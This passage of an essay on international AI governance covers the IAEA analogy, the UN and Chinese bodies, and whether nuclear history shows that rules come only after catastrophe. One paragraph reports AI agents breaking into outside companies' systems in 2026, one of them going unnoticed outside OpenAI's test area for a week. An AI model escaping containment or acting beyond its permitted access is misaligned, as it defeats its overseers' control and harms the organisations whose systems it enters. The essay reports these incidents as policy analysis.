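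On the other hand, a threshold on the most powerful projects would apply to OpenAI before almost anyone else. Lehane (2026), writing as OpenAI's head of global affairs in *The AI policy window is open*, has also since called for mandatory federal safety requirements and endorsed four California bills, some of which the company had earlier declined to support. All four had already passed the legislature, so endorsing them took less commitment than lobbying for them early would have. Even if Nolan was right about the motive, his charge is a reason to keep the companies from writing the rules, but it doesn't settle whether inspections would work.

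Hatz defends the comparison more broadly. She finds that scholars use nuclear history to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to learn what is likely to fail, and to make it possible to discuss ambitious proposals, whereas many critics assume it is useful only if AI resembles nuclear technology closely enough to copy its institutions. A difference between the two technologies can itself show what is likely to fail, and her example is the criticism of an IAEA for AI.

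This is a good argument for studying the IAEA but a weak one for building another. Many of the scholars she reviewed would combine functions from several institutions rather than copy any single one. Her selection may also make the analogy look somewhat more useful than it is, since she included only works that drew recommendations for AI from a nuclear case or theory, and people who found the comparison useless had little reason to write one.

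### What did governments set up instead?

The UN considered an agency but decided against it for the time being. In September 2024 an advisory body that Guterres had convened published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. The body did not recommend an international AI agency, but said governments might need one with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. Among other measures, it asked for a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, both of which the UN created.

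The panel has 40 members and a three-year remit. Its chairs, Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2023 extinction statement, and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues write that the chairs avoided policy recommendations for fear of politicizing the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met on 6 and 7 July, brought together all 193 member states, but its current mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Neither body can demand entry to a data center.

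China has gone further in building an organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and on 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. WAICO has a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first of 38 founding members to approve the agreement and that WAICO was still preparing to become fully operational.

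WAICO is a treaty-based intergovernmental body, but its stated aims differ from those of the proposed inspectorate. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an organization that promotes cooperation and global governance and keeps AI development "beneficial, safe and fair". The document mentions no inspections, audits or limits on models. EconoTimes reports a focus on practical partnerships and on building capacity in poorer countries. That focus is closer to the IAEA's work in spreading peaceful nuclear technology than to its safeguards.

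The United States has moved away from international rules. Trump told the UN on 22 September 2026 that his country "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, ABC News reported. His executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, and Tanner and colleagues note that it expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The federal government had not moved far beyond the voluntary stage of OpenAI's 2023 sequence, although some states had passed binding laws.

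### What does Altman want now?

Altman has kept returning to the idea in different forms. In New Delhi on 19 February 2026, he said that the world "may need something like an IAEA" to coordinate AI internationally, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that by May, OpenAI was backing a US-led global body with China as a member. In June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that an international organization should make it possible to slow the development of the most advanced AI when necessary. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* noted that Anthropic had made a similar statement the week before.

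Altman's most detailed recent version of the proposal appeared in the Financial Times on 1 July. He proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, analyze capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that followed the rules. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that he named the IAEA as one model, along with aviation safety rules and international financial standards. The offer of access resembles the IAEA's bargain, in which countries accept checks in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. But American leadership would make it harder to present the forum to China as neutral. SiliconANGLE also calls enforcement "the open question", since outsiders can see little of what happens inside a data center.

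At the Security Council on 23 September, Altman asked for international standards, fast reporting of incidents and secure channels for sharing them. Stanciuc reports that he wanted countries to be able to compare evidence and verify compliance. These are useful parts of an inspection system, and governments could agree on them sooner than on an agency. But they are much weaker than the authority he described in 2023, which could have restricted a company's deployment of its own model.

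The US government has already used something like that last power, without any international body taking part in the decision. SiliconANGLE reported that a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, and that the company restored Fable 5 around the start of July.

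## Does the nuclear record show that rules need a catastrophe first?

Many people in the AI policy debate think countries agreed on rules for nuclear weapons only after Hiroshima. Some conclude that AI rules should come before any comparable harm (the preventive argument). Others conclude that serious AI rules will come only after a catastrophe (the disaster-first prediction).

The dates give less support than either group assumes to the idea that rules need a catastrophe first. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima, and it probably owed more to the Cuban missile crisis, in which neither side used a nuclear weapon. Governments have also occasionally banned a weapon before anyone used it in war.

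### Predicting a disaster, warning of one and welcoming one

On 6 July 2026, the think tank Chatham House published *Britain's place in the new world order*, an essay by Yvette Cooper, then British foreign secretary. She wrote that international agreement on nuclear technology came only after the world had seen its power at Hiroshima. She continued, "We cannot afford to wait for an AI equivalent of Hiroshima before we act" (quoted in The Next Web's *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' and calls for global rules*).

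GMX's *Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper warns AI poses 'Hiroshima' threat without global rules* reports that Cooper gave hostile states, criminal groups and terrorists as examples of the danger. Hiroshima was a deliberate attack, so the comparison suits her argument better than it suits people who fear an accident. She wanted the United States and China to take part in any agreement. But as The Next Web points out, she also told Britain in her essay to expect less of Washington, which makes shared rules harder to reach.

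In the Financial Times in April 2023, the British technology investor Ian Hogarth wrote that he expected the race between AI companies to continue, and thought it would probably take "a major misuse event" to wake up the public and governments. He nonetheless urged lawmakers in the same article to question AI executives under oath, and said he would support significant regulation.

At a conference in New Delhi in early 2026, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described a conversation with an unnamed AI chief executive. The executive thought the possible scenarios were so grim that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because it would get governments to regulate, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. This is a second-hand account of a private remark, much like Nolan's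 report of what AI researchers had told him. The remark comes closer to welcoming a disaster than anything Hogarth wrote, although a person can prefer one disaster to worse ones without wanting any of them.

Geoffrey Hinton warned in November 2026 that an AI catastrophe like Chernobyl was only a matter of time, as Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*. His warning holds whether or not such a catastrophe would do any good.

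NDTV's opening paragraph presents the executive's opinion as Russell's own, but in the same interview Russell asked governments to recognize the risks early and set acceptable levels for them. In September 2023, he had complained that the technology industry had delayed regulation for so long that officials were "running around like headless chickens" (Taylor, 2023, *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree*). In February 2026, he called it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies play Russian roulette with everyone on earth (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*).

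Russell draws a different lesson from the nuclear industry. In the comparison that Koch recounts in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, people accept a one-in-a-million annual chance of a reactor meltdown, and might accept a one-in-100-million chance that AI causes human extinction. Some chief executives put the chance of extinction nearer one in ten, which is ten million times too high. The executives' figures are guesses, so the ratio is too. But a government can set such a limit, and ask a company to show that it meets the limit, without waiting for an accident.

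### What followed Hiroshima?

Scientists had proposed international control of atomic energy before the bombing. The physicist Niels Bohr took his concerns about a postwar arms race to Winston Churchill in May 1944 and to Franklin Roosevelt that August, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. Such proposals became widespread only after August 1945, when the public learned of the bomb.

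Most governments did not know the bomb existed before Hiroshima, so they could not have agreed on rules for it. The order of events in 1945 is therefore weak evidence about whether governments can regulate AI before a catastrophe, because AI's makers have been describing its dangers to them for years.

The plan that came next failed. In March 1946 an American committee, largely following Oppenheimer's advice, proposed an international authority with a worldwide monopoly on most major atomic activities. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the plan relied less on inspection than on the authority owning the facilities and materials needed to make a bomb. The committee left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union.

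Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, added enforcement to the US plan for international control of atomic energy. The resulting Baruch Plan, which he presented to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, called for "immediate and certain" punishment of violators that no country could veto in the Security Council. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban nuclear weapons first and then discuss how to check on one another. He also refused to give up the veto. The United States, worried about Soviet troops in Europe, would not surrender its bombs until controls were working.

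Neither side changed its position. When the UN's atomic commission voted on 31 December 1946, ten members supported the American proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union then blocked the plan with its veto in the Security Council.

A better-drafted plan would probably have failed too. In August 1945, Stalin had launched a crash program to build a bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, and Gromyko said some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Hatz's review includes another scholar's argument that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance.

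Zaidi and Dafoe also note that using the bomb sped up the Soviet program and restarted the British one. Hiroshima made people want controls, but it also showed governments what the weapon could do for them. An attack with AI could have both effects. An accident seems less likely to, since it would mainly show that the technology had failed.

The IAEA opened in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima. President Eisenhower had proposed it in December 1953, and 81 countries approved its statute in October 1956. David Fischer, who helped negotiate the statute and later worked for the agency, writes that the IAEA came out of "deep fears and great expectations". The hope of plentiful energy gave countries a reason to join that had nothing to do with Hiroshima.

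Even then the agency could do little at first. Eisenhower had wanted it mainly to reverse the arms race by drawing down American and Soviet stocks of bomb material. But Fischer says in *Looking back* that by 1957 the agency had no prospect of carrying out any of its four intended tasks soon. Its inspectors made their first visit in 1962, to check the design of a small reactor in Norway, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation.

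### What did the Cuban missile crisis change?

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. By the following June they had agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. In August 1963 they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Kimball and Boese describe the treaty in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* as the first agreement negotiated to regulate the two countries' nuclear competition.

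India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had already proposed a halt to nuclear testing in 1954, and support for it had grown among countries without nuclear weapons, as Duck of Minerva's *Reframing the Cuban Missile Crisis in (Postcolonial) Time and Space* recounts. Ireland had first proposed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons about ten years before governments approved the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. The Cuban Missile Crisis gave the superpowers a reason to take up these earlier proposals.

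Besides Cuba, Fischer's longer account, *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, points to the French bomb of 1960 and the Chinese bomb of 1964, which deepened the fear that many more countries would follow. According to one scholar in Hatz's review, the 1968 treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both saw an advantage in stopping the spread. In 1946 only one of them had the bomb, so they had no such shared interest.

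The missile crisis counts against the prediction that rules need a disaster first, because it was a near miss that frightened both governments into making concessions, although neither had been attacked. But it does not suggest that prevention is easy, since few near misses are so unmistakable. Its effect has also partly worn off. The last arms agreement between the United States and Russia expired in February 2026, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured* (2026).

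### Would a Chernobyl be more useful?

The quickest response in the nuclear record followed the explosion of the Chernobyl reactor on 26 April 1986. Exactly five months later, governments adopted a convention on early notification, which took effect on 27 October and now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. Under the convention, if radioactive material from an accident may cross a border and endanger another country, the government responsible must report the accident's time, place and nature.

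The convention dealt with an obvious failure, since monitors in Sweden had detected the fallout before Moscow announced the accident. It was also easy for governments to accept, because promising to report an accident did not require them to close a reactor or let anyone inspect one.

Fischer sees a wider pattern, which is the best historical evidence for the disaster-first prediction. When nuclear energy was doing well, he writes, governments with advanced nuclear industries tended to keep the IAEA at a distance, and when things went badly they gave it more to do. Chernobyl and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led them to strengthen its safety work, and the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program in 1991 led them to strengthen its inspections. But in each case the agency already existed. After an AI disaster, governments would have to build one first, which the record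 after 1945 suggests could take a decade.

A disaster like Chernobyl might therefore achieve less than the unnamed chief executive expects. Chernobyl's fastest result was a duty to report accidents, and California passed a law with a similar duty for AI developers in 2025 without a disaster on that scale.

Some rules also came before any harm. In October 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army is known to have used one in battle. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty created the first zone free of nuclear weapons, though nobody lived there, according to the IAEA's chronology. Both were fairly easy to accept. Blinding lasers were a narrow class of weapon, and armies kept the lasers they used for measuring distance and guiding bombs. The most powerful AI systems are worth far more to the companies and governments that have them than blinding lasers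 were to armies.

A catastrophe has been neither sufficient nor necessary for rules. Hiroshima did not produce effective control of nuclear weapons, and governments banned blinding lasers without a disaster. Demanding rules seem more likely after a scare, especially when someone has already drafted them and the main rivals fear the same thing. But this pattern comes from a handful of cases, most of them nuclear, so it cannot support a confident forecast about AI.

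### Has the prediction held up since 2023?

The British government's response to AI risk was an early counterexample, because no catastrophe had prompted it. In June 2023, two months after Hogarth's article appeared, the government chose him to lead a new taskforce on the safety of advanced AI. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and began by testing models that companies agreed to share, but it did not regulate anyone.

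Binding laws followed. The European Union's AI Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation of the New York law is up to $1 million (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). The law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine is less than 0.2 percent of any covered developer's annual revenue.

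The two American laws mainly require companies to disclose more about what they are doing to the public and officials. That is useful, but it is much weaker than giving an inspector the power to hold back a model.

In 2026, AI models broke into real companies' systems. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that the agent behind July's attack on Hugging Face had been outside OpenAI's test area for a week before OpenAI noticed. By September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models entered outside systems during security tests. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar break-ins.

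The public reaction was muted at first. Luciana Berger, who sits in the House of Lords and campaigns with ControlAI, told Ahmed she could not believe how far down the news she had to scroll to find the OpenAI attack. Members of both parties in the US Congress had just introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, and more than 125 British lawmakers were backing a campaign to have superintelligence recognized as a security threat.

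The voluntary White House accord followed on 29 September. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The break-ins may have encouraged the accord, but the timing alone does not show that they did. They did not cause SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which both became law in 2025.

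Whether Hogarth was right depends on what counts as serious. The prediction has already failed if binding national or regional laws are enough, but not if only binding international control of the most powerful projects will do, because no such control exists yet. In December 2026, *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) was still urging Britain to use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to lead on global guardrails. Like the plan in Cooper's essay five months earlier, this one depended on the United States and China.

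People who make the prediction should say in advance which rules would prove them wrong. Otherwise they can dismiss every new law as not serious. Even if only international control counts, its absence does not show that a catastrophe would bring it about. Rivalry between the United States and China could block an agreement after a disaster, much as US-Soviet rivalry did in 1946.

### What if there is no single Hiroshima?

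Both conclusions assume an event that everyone would recognize. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research center at Stanford University, disputes this. It compares AI to a nuclear winter, the uncertain chain of effects on the climate and food supply that could follow a nuclear war. It argues that AI-powered disinformation, polarizing algorithms and mass-produced fake media are already causing similar cascading harm while commentators wait for "machine overlords".

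The objection is a good one. If AI's harm builds up slowly and experts disagree about its cause, governments may never get the shock that the disaster-first prediction requires. Cooper's argument would also be somewhat weaker, because nobody could say which event the rules had to precede. The comparison with nuclear winter is a little strained, though, because a nuclear winter would begin with a war that nobody could miss.

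Slow harm can lead to a treaty. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer, two years after scientists reported severe losses over Antarctica. They had measurements that were hard to dispute, and manufacturers could develop substitutes. Governments have much less evidence of that quality about AI. Incident reporting could show a trend before any single case is dramatic, which is one reason to take it more seriously than its modest penalties suggest.

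At the other extreme, a disaster could be too large to learn from. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that future technologies, unlike the bomb, may not produce visceral harm before governments try to control them. To work as a warning, an AI disaster would have to frighten governments, have a clear cause and leave them able to respond. The extinction that Hinton and the company leaders warned about in 2023 would leave no government to respond, so any rules against it would have to come first.
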